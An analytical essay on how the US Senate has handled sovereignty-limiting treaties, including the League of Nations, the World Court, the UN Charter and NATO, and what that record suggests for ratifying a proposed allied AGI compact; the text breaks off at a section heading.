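# What the US Senate's Record on Sovereignty-Limiting Treaties Suggests for an Allied Agreement on AGI

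## How the United States binds itself to other countries

The United States Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur", an approval lawyers call the Senate's advice and consent. The rule matters most for agreements that limit what the country may do later. The Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations and has never held a floor vote on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But it approved the UN Charter, the NATO alliance and a chemical weapons treaty that allows foreign inspectors into American factories. Several similarly important commitments never went to the Senate as treaties.

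The Senate's record bears on proposals for an allied AGI compact, a binding agreement that would give US allies a share in decisions about, or gains from, a US-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one detailed version of such a compact. It is a tentative draft from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Nine founding countries would run a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but the largest decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders.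 A president could sign such an agreement immediately, but whether it became binding and lasted would depend on American law and Senate politics.

What a state gives up in such a bargain is its sovereignty cost, the freedom of action it loses. The cost takes four forms:

- A duty to do something or to refrain from it: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".
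- An outside body's decisions: the Genocide Convention sends disputes between its parties to the International Court of Justice.
- Foreign inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention admits international inspectors to private chemical plants.
- Another state's veto: in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without British consent.

Almost any agreement imposes some duty, even a routine one on double taxation, so knowing that a duty exists is of little use without knowing how heavy it is. The Forethought draft imposes a heavy one by banning frontier training outside the project. It also leaves decisions to a board and gives the other founders a partial veto.

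### Treaties and the alternatives to them

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American law uses the word only for agreements made with the Senate's advice and consent, and calls the rest executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a survey for Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), sorts executive agreements by the source of the president's authority. Congress authorizes a congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), through an ordinary law passed before or after the signing. A sole executive agreement, like the 1973 one that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, for instance to settle how a military base will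 run. Political commitments, such as the Helsinki Accords that 35 countries signed in 1975, carry moral and political weight but create no legal obligation.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Binding in international law? | Force in domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | Equal to a federal statute if self-executing; otherwise needs an implementing law |
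| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by ordinary law | Yes | Equal to a federal statute, with the same proviso |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Can override state law; generally yields to a federal statute on matters within Congress's powers |
| Political commitment | The president alone | No | None |

"Self-executing" means that courts can apply a provision directly, without further legislation. A provision that is not self-executing still binds the United States under international law, so the country can breach it if Congress doesn't pass the legislation needed to comply. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself authorise federal spending, and some have suggested that it cannot create crimes either. An agreement that funded data centres, or made it a crime to train a forbidden model, would therefore need legislation from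 both houses of Congress, even after two thirds of the Senate had voted for it. A later Congress can also override a self-executing treaty in domestic law, because American courts apply whichever is newer when a statute and such a treaty conflict. The partner country would then have only a claim under international law.

The United States makes far more executive agreements than treaties. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, nearly seventeen to one, and reports that use of the Senate treaty process has since dropped significantly. Congress still has a role in most executive agreements, because it passed a statute for them in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements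 (Part I)* (2023).

No court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate. When opponents of NAFTA sued because it had bypassed the two-thirds vote, a federal appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question that judges could not decide. The State Department weighs eight factors when choosing a form, including the commitment or risk for the whole nation, past practice with similar agreements, and Congress's preference. In practice, the choice often follows custom. Agreements on mutual defence, arms control, human rights and extradition have mostly gone to the Senate as treaties, while trade agreements have mostly gone through ordinary law. A statute also generally bars the executive branch from limiting American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. An AGI compact would fall partly into both categories, since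 it would look like both a commercial joint venture and a limit on a strategic technology.

Whether an agreement is submitted as a treaty or as ordinary legislation can decide whether it is approved. In 1844 the Senate defeated a treaty to annex Texas by 35 votes to 16, and the next year, as Annenberg Classroom recounts, Congress annexed Texas by a resolution that needed only a majority in each house. Similarly, senators rejected a 1932 treaty with Canada on the St Lawrence Seaway, and Congress later approved the project by legislation. The advantage of legislation is smaller today than these episodes suggest. Opponents can usually filibuster an ordinary bill, and ending debate takes 60 senators, so legislation tends to need 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67, and it must also pass the House.

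Political commitments, which are non-binding, avoid both hurdles, but since September 2023 the State Department has had to report significant ones to Congress every month. Bradley notes that the law exempts those made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. This exemption is large, and a government could plausibly use it for an understanding about military AI.

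### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates and signs treaties. The framers of the Constitution seem to have wanted the Senate to advise during the talks, but George Washington found a 1789 visit to the chamber so frustrating that the practice soon lapsed, and presidents began submitting finished texts. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service reference study for the Senate, explains that senators therefore often face a package they can accept or block but can hardly change, especially when many countries have traded concessions to reach it. The usual remedy is to consult senators during the negotiations, and the Senate has sent observer groups to arms control talks for this reason.

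After a treaty is signed, the president decides whether and when to send it to the Senate. Once sent, it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, whatever its subject. The committee can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that doing nothing is easy because a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends every two years. The treaty stays before the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back to the president. If a Congress ends after the committee has reported a treaty but before the full Senate has finished with it, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again.

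The majority leader then decides whether to bring the treaty to the floor, and nobody can force a reluctant leader to do so. If the leader moves to take up a particular treaty from legislative session, the motion is not debatable, so opponents cannot filibuster it. On the floor, senators may first amend the text of the treaty. They then consider the resolution of ratification, which is what they vote on. Often they agree unanimously to skip straight to the resolution. Opponents can filibuster at this stage, but this matters less than it does for a bill, because a treaty with the votes to pass already has more than the 60 needed to end debate. A filibuster still uses up days of floor time that the leader may want for something else.

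The Senate's consent does not by itself bind the United States to a treaty. The president must still ratify it by signing a formal instrument, and may refuse to. The government then exchanges that instrument with the other country or, if the treaty has many parties, deposits it at an agreed place. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have done the same.

### Two thirds for consent, a simple majority for conditions

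Consent requires at least two votes in favour for every vote against. With all 100 senators present, 67 can approve a treaty and 34 can block it. If only 90 take part, 60 can approve and 31 can block, so an opponent's absence slightly helps the treaty. For major treaties, the leadership normally picks a day when most senators can attend.

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and they can come from as few as seventeen states or from a single party. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so any treaty that splits the Senate along party lines fails. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected to the two-thirds rule at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 because it let a minority control the will of the majority. The delegates rejected a proposal to remove it, and doing so now would take a constitutional amendment.

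Nearly every Senate decision on a treaty before the final vote needs only a simple majority, including decisions on the conditions that senators attach to their consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) gives examples of several kinds. A reservation changes or excludes a legal obligation for the United States. When the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, for example, it reserved the right to use them where doing so would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding states how the United States reads a term; one specified that "armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not cover riots. A declaration gives the Senate's view on policy or on whether the treaty is self-executing. Senators also add procedural conditions, such as requiring the president to certify something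 to them before ratifying.

A vote count can hide how the two thresholds interact. Fifty-one senators can write a reservation into the resolution against the wishes of the other 49. A group of 34 cannot do that, but it can demand a reservation in exchange for its votes, and a president who already has a simple majority has to bargain with that group. The Genocide Convention shows how a reservation can reduce a treaty's limits on sovereignty. The Senate consented with the reservation that no dispute involving the United States could go to the International Court of Justice without specific American consent in each case, which removed most of the court's power over the country.

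The president must accept the Senate's conditions in order to ratify a treaty, and other parties may object to a reservation. Under the usual international rules, a party that doesn't object within a year is treated as having accepted it. Tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil in the 1960s never entered into force because the Senate's reservations proved unacceptable. If performance of the whole treaty is essential to its purpose, every party must accept the reservation. This stricter rule could well apply to a compact in which each founder restrains itself because the others do. Amending the treaty's text is harder still, because the president has to reopen negotiations.

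### Why most failures never reach a vote

The Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21 by 1999, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. The most famous rejection is the Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations. The CRS study counts only three more definitive rejections between that treaty's final defeat in 1920 and 2001: a treaty with Turkey, the St Lawrence treaty, and membership of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court. A few other treaties, including the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, lost a vote but technically remained pending in committee.

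The Senate rarely votes a treaty down, mostly because it prefers to leave unwanted treaties in committee. A public rejection embarrasses the negotiators, makes the country look divided and sours relations with the other parties. Leaving the treaty in committee blocks it without doing this harm, and keeps open the chance that a later Senate will be friendlier. A single well-placed senator can cause the delay. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held up the test ban treaty for almost two years by insisting that the committee first consider two agreements the administration had not yet submitted.

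Some treaties do not reach the committee. The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995, but an article in The Conversation reports that neither Bill Clinton nor Barack Obama submitted it to the Senate, because conservative Republicans opposed it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets international rules for treaties, reached the Senate in 1971 but stalled when the State Department and the committee could not agree on conditions. The United States has not ratified it, although American officials rely on much of it as customary law.

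The Senate's approval rate of nearly 99 percent for treaties is a poor guide to whether it would approve an AGI compact. The count includes many uncontroversial treaties and leaves out those that presidents and committee chairmen held back because they expected to lose the vote. The Treaty of Versailles is unusual in that its opponents let it come to a vote, in 1919 and again in 1920.

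## The League of Nations, rejected in 1919 and 1920

The Treaty of Versailles made peace with Germany, and its first 26 articles created the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, had made the League his main aim at the Paris peace conference. Because he put it in the peace treaty, senators could not approve one without the other. Republicans had won control of Congress in November 1918. When Wilson delivered the treaty in July 1919, it went to Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, the Republican leader in the Senate and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The two men detested each other, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*.

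### Article 10 and the power to declare war

Most of the argument was about Article 10 of the Covenant, the League's founding charter. Members promised in that article to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" the territory and political independence of every other member (reprinted in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations*, 2021). If someone attacked or threatened a member, the League's Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, would "advise upon the means by which this obligation shall be fulfilled". The promise lasted as long as a country stayed in the League, and it covered the borders of colonial empires as well as small new states.

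When Wilson met the Foreign Relations Committee at the White House on 19 August 1919, he denied that Article 10 affected Congress's constitutional power to declare war. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), records his reasons. The Council could offer advice only if it was unanimous, so the United States could block any advice it disliked, except in a dispute of its own. Governments were free to reject the advice anyway, and the underlying promise was "a moral, not a legal, obligation". Yet Wilson also called Article 10 the backbone of the Covenant, and said the League would be little more than a debating society without it. These claims were hard to reconcile, because the promise would deter an aggressor only if the aggressor expected members to keep it, and the more firmly the United States had promised, the harder it would be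 for Congress to refuse.

William Borah, a Republican from Idaho, based his case against the League on the pressure it would put on Congress to go to war. In a November 1919 speech, printed in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (1919), he accepted that Congress would keep its legal power over war. But he argued that once an American delegate had voted in the Council for a course that needed soldiers, Congress would have only a "bare technical right to refuse", which it would not dare to use. Borah thought the unanimity rule gave no protection, because one delegate would still be making a decision that belonged to both houses of Congress. A similar objection could apply to an AGI compact. Forethought's draft gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, but the executive branch would presumably cast them, and Congress could face decisions that an American official had already approved.

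Some Democrats disliked Article 10 too. In the debate of 19 March 1920, Hoke Smith of Georgia pointed out that the Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time (Congressional Record, 1920). This lets voters remove representatives who spend money on wars the public opposes. Article 10 would put a standing duty on every later Congress, whatever voters thought of the particular war. Smith imagined American soldiers helping Japan to hold Korea, or Britain to hold Egypt, against outsiders who came to free them. He added that if the League had existed during the American Revolution, France would have been obliged to help Britain keep its colonies. Smith expected Congress to break the promise in such a case, and thought this a good reason not to make it.

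### Lodge's fourteen reservations

Lodge proposed that the Senate consent to the treaty with fourteen reservations. Under the second, which dealt with Article 10, the United States "assumes no obligation" to protect another country's borders or independence, or to send its forces anywhere under the treaty, unless Congress votes to do so in the particular case. Wilson read Article 10 as giving Congress a duty that it was free not to perform, while under Lodge's reservation there would be no duty until Congress created one.

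Nine of the fourteen reservations changed what the United States would owe other countries, or what outside bodies could decide for it.

| Subject | Under the treaty | With Lodge's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Members preserve one another's territory and independence | No duty unless Congress votes for it case by case |
| Domestic questions | The Council finds whether a dispute is domestic | The United States alone decides |
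| Monroe Doctrine, the US policy against European intervention in the Americas | The Covenant leaves the doctrine unaffected | The United States alone interprets it and accepts no arbitration or League inquiry |
| Shantung, a Chinese province | Germany's rights there pass to Japan | The United States withholds its assent |
| Reparation Commission | The commission's work could affect US trade with Germany | Any interference needs Congress's approval |
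| Arms limits | A member that has adopted a limit needs the Council's consent to exceed it | The United States may exceed it if at war or under threat of invasion |
| Sanctions | Members cut off dealings with the people of a state that breaks the Covenant | Such people may go on dealing with Americans if they live outside that state |
| International Labor Organization | Members of the League join it | No assent until Congress provides for American representation |
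| Voting | Britain and its dominions have several votes | Decisions do not bind the United States if an empire has cast more than one vote |

The other five reservations mostly restated American law or settled which branch of government would act. Congress would have to approve the country's League representatives, its contributions to League expenses, and any mandate to govern a former German or Ottoman territory. Another protected the existing rights of American citizens. The remaining one made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations before leaving the League, which was already how Wilson read the Covenant. But it also let Congress give notice of withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. Joseph Robinson, an Arkansas Democrat, objected that this left the president out of the decision.

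The division between the two groups is rough. The reservation on expenses, for instance, restated the constitutional rule that only Congress can appropriate money, but also made the duty to pay conditional. Still, Wilson was right that the reservations went beyond interpretation, though many of them, as Lodge's supporters argued, took nothing important from the League.

Lodge needed only simple majorities to attach the reservations. The most awkward condition required at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan to accept the reservations before the United States joined. It passed by 48 votes to 40 on 7 November 1919, according to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70* in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Voteview also records votes of 50 to 35 on withdrawal (Vote 75) and 54 to 40 on the Reparation Commission (Vote 100), so none of the three majorities reached two thirds.

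The same senators turned down harsher proposals. An amendment to the treaty's text that would have given the United States as many votes as the whole British Empire failed by 38 to 40 (Voteview, Vote 54). Senators also rejected, by 36 to 56, a reservation that would have kept any question touching national "honor and interest" away from the League (Vote 110). They voted 61 to 30 against a proposal by Philander Knox of Pennsylvania to take little from the treaty beyond peace with Germany and a share in indemnities (Vote 114). Most senators therefore seem to have wanted a limited membership, not just a way to wreck the treaty.

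Wilson had told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in August that he would not mind a separate statement of how the United States understood the Covenant. He objected to putting it in the resolution of ratification, because every other government would then have to accept it, including the German assembly at Weimar, and other countries would add their own reservations. This worry was reasonable in the summer, but it became weaker once Britain and France indicated, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that they would accept Lodge's terms.

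### Four blocs and no winning text

The Senate had 96 members in 1919, so a treaty needed 64 votes if everyone took part. Senators fell into four groups:

- Wilson's Democrats, about forty in number, wanted the treaty as it stood, or with interpretations that Wilson could accept.
- The mild reservationists were a small group of Republicans who wanted to join the League and would have settled for softer conditions. Porter McCumber of North Dakota went furthest in Wilson's direction.
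- The strong reservationists, including Lodge, would join only on terms that changed the obligations.
- The irreconcilables, Borah among them, opposed the League on any terms. The Council on Foreign Relations puts their number at a dozen.

The irreconcilables had far fewer than the 33 votes needed to block a treaty in a full Senate. But they could join Wilson's Democrats in voting against a text with reservations, and join the reservationists in voting against a text without reservations.

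On 18 November, the day before the final votes, Wilson wrote to Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska, who led the Democrats supporting the treaty. Wilson said that Lodge's resolution provided for "the nullification of the treaty" and that the treaty's supporters should vote against the resolution. He thought a genuine resolution of ratification would then probably be possible.

The Senate voted first on the treaty with Lodge's reservations, which failed because Wilson's Democrats and the irreconcilables both opposed it. The Senate then agreed by 63 to 30 to reconsider, according to Voteview's Vote 130. Democrats spent hours trying and failing to win over the mild reservationists, according to a newspaper report in the Utah Digital Newspapers archive, and Lodge's version lost again. The last vote, on the treaty without reservations, also failed (Voteview, Vote 139). McCumber was the only Republican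 who voted for it.

| Date | Text | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With 14 reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | The same, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With 15 reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

The 39 senators who first voted for Lodge's text and the 38 who voted for Wilson's were mostly different people. Even if a few voted for both, well over 64 senators voted to join the League on some terms, though 64 might not have voted for any one set of terms. Each side preferred no treaty that day to the other side's treaty, perhaps because each expected another chance.

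After a bipartisan conference in January 1920, which Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* mentions, the Senate took up the treaty again and revised the reservations. It added a fifteenth, which expressed sympathy for Irish self-government. It also made the reservation on Article 10 stricter, ruling out any duty to use American resources or economic pressure as well as troops. The Article 10 reservation passed 54 to 26, with support from every Republican who voted and about half the Democrats.

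Lodge also changed how the allies would accept the reservations. They no longer had to exchange formal notes, and silence would count as consent. But all of the other signatories, which Lodge thought numbered 32, now had to accept, so an objection from any one of them would have kept the United States out until that country dropped it.

By March the two parties' leading proposals on Article 10 were very close. Furnifold Simmons, a North Carolina Democrat, had offered a substitute under which the United States would use its "friendly offices" to help a threatened member but would assume no obligation to use its forces or resources unless Congress decided otherwise. The Senate set it aside by 45 to 34, with only Democrats voting to keep it. Robert Owen of Oklahoma told his fellow Democrats that the difference between this text and Lodge's was "tweedledum and tweedledee". Owen was trying to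 win votes for the treaty and had reason to play down the gap, but both texts removed the automatic duty that Wilson had called the backbone of the Covenant.

Wilson still wanted Democrats to vote no. In a letter of 8 March he wrote that he could not tell a nullifier from "a mild nullifier". Twenty-one Democrats defied him and joined 28 Republicans in favour, while 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans voted against. The 49 to 35 vote was seven short of two-thirds, so the treaty would have passed if seven of those 23 Democrats had changed sides.

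Absences did not affect the shortfall. Twelve senators missed the vote. According to the Congressional Record, eight of them would have voted yes and four no, because senators had arranged the absences in groups of two supporters and one opponent to match the two-thirds rule. With everyone present, the result would have been 57 to 39, still seven votes short.

Even with seven more votes, the United States might not have joined the League, since Wilson could still have refused to ratify the treaty. Hitchcock said on the Senate floor that Wilson was unlikely to accept the treaty in this form. The Senate then voted 47 to 37 to return it to him. In 1921 the Senate approved a separate treaty with Germany that left out the League.

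In July 1919, Wilson submitted a companion treaty promising France immediate American help against an unprovoked German attack, but the Senate never considered it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*.

### Wilson, party rivalry and sovereignty

The historian Thomas Bailey (1957) argued that Wilson's personality and character largely caused the defeat. The March roll call supports much of this. Owen told the Senate that he knew of no Democrat who would oppose the resolution if Wilson did not want it to fail. Irvine Lenroot, a Wisconsin Republican, said the treaty could not pass until the president released his followers. Since senators from both parties said Wilson was holding back Democratic votes, he probably was. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that the treaty would probably have passed if Wilson had compromised.

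Wilson refused to compromise before he fell ill, so his illness cannot have caused the refusal, though it may have kept him from changing his mind as the votes approached. In July 1919 he said that he would "consent to nothing" and that the Senate must take its medicine. He collapsed during a speaking tour in late September and had a major stroke about a week later. Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*, a textbook account, describes him sending instructions from his bedroom for Democrats to hold firm.

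Wilson had been willing to bargain earlier. After meeting members of Congress in March 1919, he returned to Paris and obtained explicit wording on the Monroe Doctrine, domestic questions and the right to withdraw. He seems to have thought he had already made his concessions.

Party rivalry clearly shaped the contest. During the Paris talks, Lodge gathered 39 senators' signatures on a statement of doubts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Treaty of Versailles Remembered* recounts that he then delayed by spending two weeks reading the treaty aloud, sometimes to an empty committee room, and another six on public hearings. His fear of another Republican split, like the one that had let Wilson win the presidency in 1912, gave the irreconcilables influence over him beyond their numbers. They were also strong on his committee, where six of the ten Republicans would oppose the treaty in March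 1920 even with reservations attached. Historians still disagree about whether Lodge wanted the treaty to pass on his terms or to fail.

Yet both parties split in March 1920 over the version of the treaty that came closest to passing. Partisanship alone cannot explain the result, because 28 Republicans voted to join a weakened version of a Democratic president's League.

Many senators also sincerely disagreed about how much freedom of action to give up, and both parties were divided on the question. Hoke Smith, a Democrat, refused to accept Article 10 unchanged, but he voted for the treaty once Lodge's reservation, a condition in the resolution, had limited the article enough to meet his objection. No reservation could have satisfied Borah, because he thought the League would still draw the United States into European affairs.

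### The World Court vote of 1935

Fifteen years later the Senate considered a much smaller commitment. The Permanent Court of International Justice, usually called the World Court, decided legal disputes between countries, and joining would not have obliged the United States to take part in any case without its consent. Wilson and Lodge were dead. Three Republican presidents had supported membership, and so did Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat. Roosevelt's party held more than two thirds of the Senate after the elections of November 1934, and The Spectator's *America and the Court* (1935) reports that people generally assumed the president would have no trouble.

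The vote on 29 January 1935 was 52 to 36, a clear majority but once more seven votes short of two-thirds. Rare Newspapers' *U.S. refuses to join world court* transcribes New York Times headlines that read "Concessions Are Futile" and reported that direct pressure from the White House had failed. Twenty Democrats had defied the president, according to the headline of Papers Past's *Defeat for Mr Roosevelt*, a New Zealand press report.

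The Harvard Crimson's *The World Court* blamed the Senate's rejection of the Court on a single weekend of propaganda by Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large radio audience, and the Hearst newspapers. Coughlin had said that joining the Court to keep the peace "strongly stinks of diplomatic deceit". The campaign may well have changed the few votes that decided the outcome.

But the opposition was already large. On the Friday before that weekend, George Norris of Nebraska had proposed that no American dispute go to the Court without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Voteview's *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 2* records that the amendment lost by 37 to 47. Its 37 supporters outnumbered by one the 36 senators who defeated the treaty four days later, though a senator could back the amendment without opposing membership. The amendment would also have tightened existing practice.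 *The United States Senate and the World Court* (1935), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, cites a list of forty disputes that presidents had sent to arbitration without Senate action.

Public opinion is also a doubtful explanation. The same comment notes a November 1934 ballot in 36 Massachusetts districts, in which 62.3 percent of voters favoured joining the League itself. One state is weak evidence about the country, but the result suggests that the blocking third in the Senate was more hostile than many voters.

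The comparison with 1920 is limited because by 1935 the country had been through years of economic depression and senators had watched the League struggle, which may have made them warier of foreign commitments than their predecessors. The obligation was small on paper, but that did little to reassure opponents who, like Coughlin, suspected deceit. Supporters of an AGI compact could meet the same suspicion if they began with a modest agreement and hoped to expand it later.

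Different minorities also blocked the two measures. In March 1920, counting absentees, only fifteen Republicans opposed membership with reservations, and they could not have stopped the treaty without Democrats who were following Wilson. In 1935 the opponents reached a blocking third against the wishes of a popular president whose own party had enough votes to approve the measure.

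## The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, approved in 1945 and 1949

On 28 July 1945, ten years after it turned down the World Court, the Senate approved the Charter of the United Nations by 89 votes to 2. Five senators missed the vote, and only one of them, Hiram Johnson of California, would have voted no, according to the Congressional Record (1945). The two opponents, William Langer of North Dakota and Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota, were both Republicans, but 35 other Republicans voted for the Charter, according to the Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945). On 21 July 1949 the Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, by 82 to 13. It attached no reservations to either treaty.

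### A Charter with an American veto

Franklin Roosevelt involved Congress before the UN Charter was drafted. In 1943, the House passed a resolution by J. William Fulbright in favour of joining an international organisation, and the Senate passed a similar one by Tom Connally of Texas. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Harry Truman presented the finished Charter to the Senate on 2 July. He told senators that both houses had "had a hand in shaping" the proposals behind it (Truman Library, 1945).

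Roosevelt had also put senators on the delegation that negotiated the Charter in San Francisco. Connally, a Democrat, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan was one of the most influential Republicans in the Senate. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes Vandenberg's appointment as a way to avoid Wilson's difficulties. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, Vandenberg and another Republican, John Foster Dulles, worked especially on Latin American questions because they expected the Senate to insist on traditional American influence in the region. Lodge had needed a reservation to protect the Monroe Doctrine in 1919, whereas Vandenberg could protect the same interest while the text was still being negotiated, and then defend the result in the Senate as partly his own work.

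The Charter set up a Security Council of eleven members, five of them permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Important decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so each of the five had a veto. The Soviet Union wanted a strong veto to protect its position in Eastern Europe, and Origins reports that the argument nearly wrecked the conference. The five agreed that a permanent member could veto decisions but could not stop the Council from discussing a subject.

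On paper, the Security Council had more power than the League's Council, which could only advise. Security Council decisions on threats to peace, including economic sanctions, bind every UN member. But the American veto was stronger than the one Wilson had offered. In the League, a country's vote did not count in its own dispute, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement even against itself. The Council therefore could not order the United States to do anything, or punish it, unless an American delegate agreed, so enforcement mainly limited the sovereignty of countries without permanent seats.

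Some senators disliked this inequality. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire said the framers of the American Constitution would never have let a few states veto the rest, but he voted for the Charter. Langer quoted him with approval and then repeated Hoke Smith's 1920 argument about French help in the American Revolution.

A veto lets a country block collective action it doesn't want, but it doesn't help when the country needs other governments' permission to act. Under an AGI compact on Forethought's model, the largest decisions would need other founders' votes as well as American ones, so the United States could block those decisions but couldn't make them alone.

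### Who would decide on troops

Article 43 of the Charter provided for agreements in which each country would specify the forces it would supply to the Security Council. During the debate, senators asked how the United States would approve such an agreement. Some wanted a two-thirds Senate vote, according to a New York Times report carried in the Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945). Truman settled the matter the day before the vote on the Charter, when he sent a message from the Potsdam conference in Germany promising to ask Congress to approve any agreement "by appropriate legislation". Scott Lucas of Illinois welcomed the promise because it ruled out a deal made by the president alone. The promise also gave the House a say and meant that a third of the Senate could not block an agreement.

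Congress put the promise into law in the United Nations Participation Act, which the Senate passed by 65 to 7 on 4 December 1945, according to the website History. The president could negotiate an agreement on forces, but Congress had to approve it. The president could then supply the agreed forces without another vote, but the act gave no authority to send more. This largely met Borah's 1919 objection that one American delegate's vote could commit the country to a war, because Congress would set the limit on forces beforehand.

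No country ever made an Article 43 agreement to provide troops to the Security Council, so the United States has never been obligated to supply any to the UN. The UN Participation Act did less to protect Congress's war powers from the president. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, the Security Council recommended helping the South, and Truman sent American forces without asking Congress for authorization.

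### Senators help to write the North Atlantic Treaty

In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a mutual defence treaty in Brussels. The Truman administration wanted to associate the United States with them, and the State Department asked Vandenberg, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, to draft a resolution of support. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions* notes that Vandenberg had once been known as an isolationist, and that the administration had worked hard to encourage his change of mind.

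The Senate adopted the Vandenberg Resolution on 11 June 1948 by 64 votes to 6. The resolution favoured associating the United States "by constitutional process" with regional defence arrangements based on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the first phrase assured senators that they, not the president, would have the final say on an alliance. The reference to self-help meant that the Europeans were expected to pay for much of their own defence. Later that month the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and negotiations on a treaty sped up.

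The resolution was not binding, but it gave the negotiators the Senate's terms ten months before the treaty was signed. In 1919, most senators saw the Covenant only after Wilson had a draft.

European governments wanted wording that clearly obliged the United States to fight, according to American Heritage's *NATO's Nativity*. Senators would not give up Congress's power over war. State Department officials consulted the Foreign Relations Committee throughout, and the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025) traces three parts of the text to its members:

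- Article 3 commits the allies to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack, but leaves each of them to decide how.
- Article 5 lets each ally respond to an attack with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".
- Article 11 has the allies carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes".

Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, opened the committee's hearings in April 1949 by thanking its members for their suggestions. He told them an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war, because only Congress could declare war. The committee approved the treaty 13 to 0. The most persistent critics at the hearings were Forrest Donnell of Missouri and Arthur Watkins of Utah, two Republicans who did not sit on the committee and had played no part in the drafting. This fits the idea that senators support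 a text they helped to write, but it isn't strong evidence, since the committee may have been friendlier to the alliance from the start.

### Article 5 and Article 10 of the Covenant

The two articles answer the same questions differently.

| | Article 10 of the League Covenant | Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Countries protected | Every League member, including its colonies | The other allies, in Europe and the North Atlantic area |
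| Trigger | "External aggression"; the Council also advises on threats | "An armed attack" |
| Duty | To "respect and preserve" members' territory and independence | To treat the attack as one on all the allies, and to assist with "such action as it deems necessary" |
| Who chooses the response | Each member, on the Council's advice | Each ally |
| Use of force | Not mentioned | Named as one option |
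| Timing | Not mentioned | "Forthwith" |
| National constitutions | Not mentioned | Article 11 leaves each ally to follow its own |
| Leaving | Two years' notice | No exit for the first twenty years, then one year's notice (Article 13) |

Article 10 of the League Covenant committed members to preserve each other's territory and independence against outside attack. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits allies to help a member that is attacked, but lets each ally decide what help is needed. An ally that sent weapons but no soldiers could therefore plausibly claim to have kept its promise, even if the victim lost the war. A League member that did the same would have found that claim much harder to defend.

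Article 5 is still a heavier commitment than Lodge wanted. Under his reservation the United States owed nothing until Congress voted, whereas Article 5 requires an ally to take some action promptly, and presumably in good faith. The treaty also barred members from leaving before 1969, a stricter rule than the Covenant's. In effect the Senate accepted a promise weaker than Wilson's but stronger than Lodge's, and limited it to a dozen countries whose security most senators already cared about.

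### Taft's case and the defeated reservations

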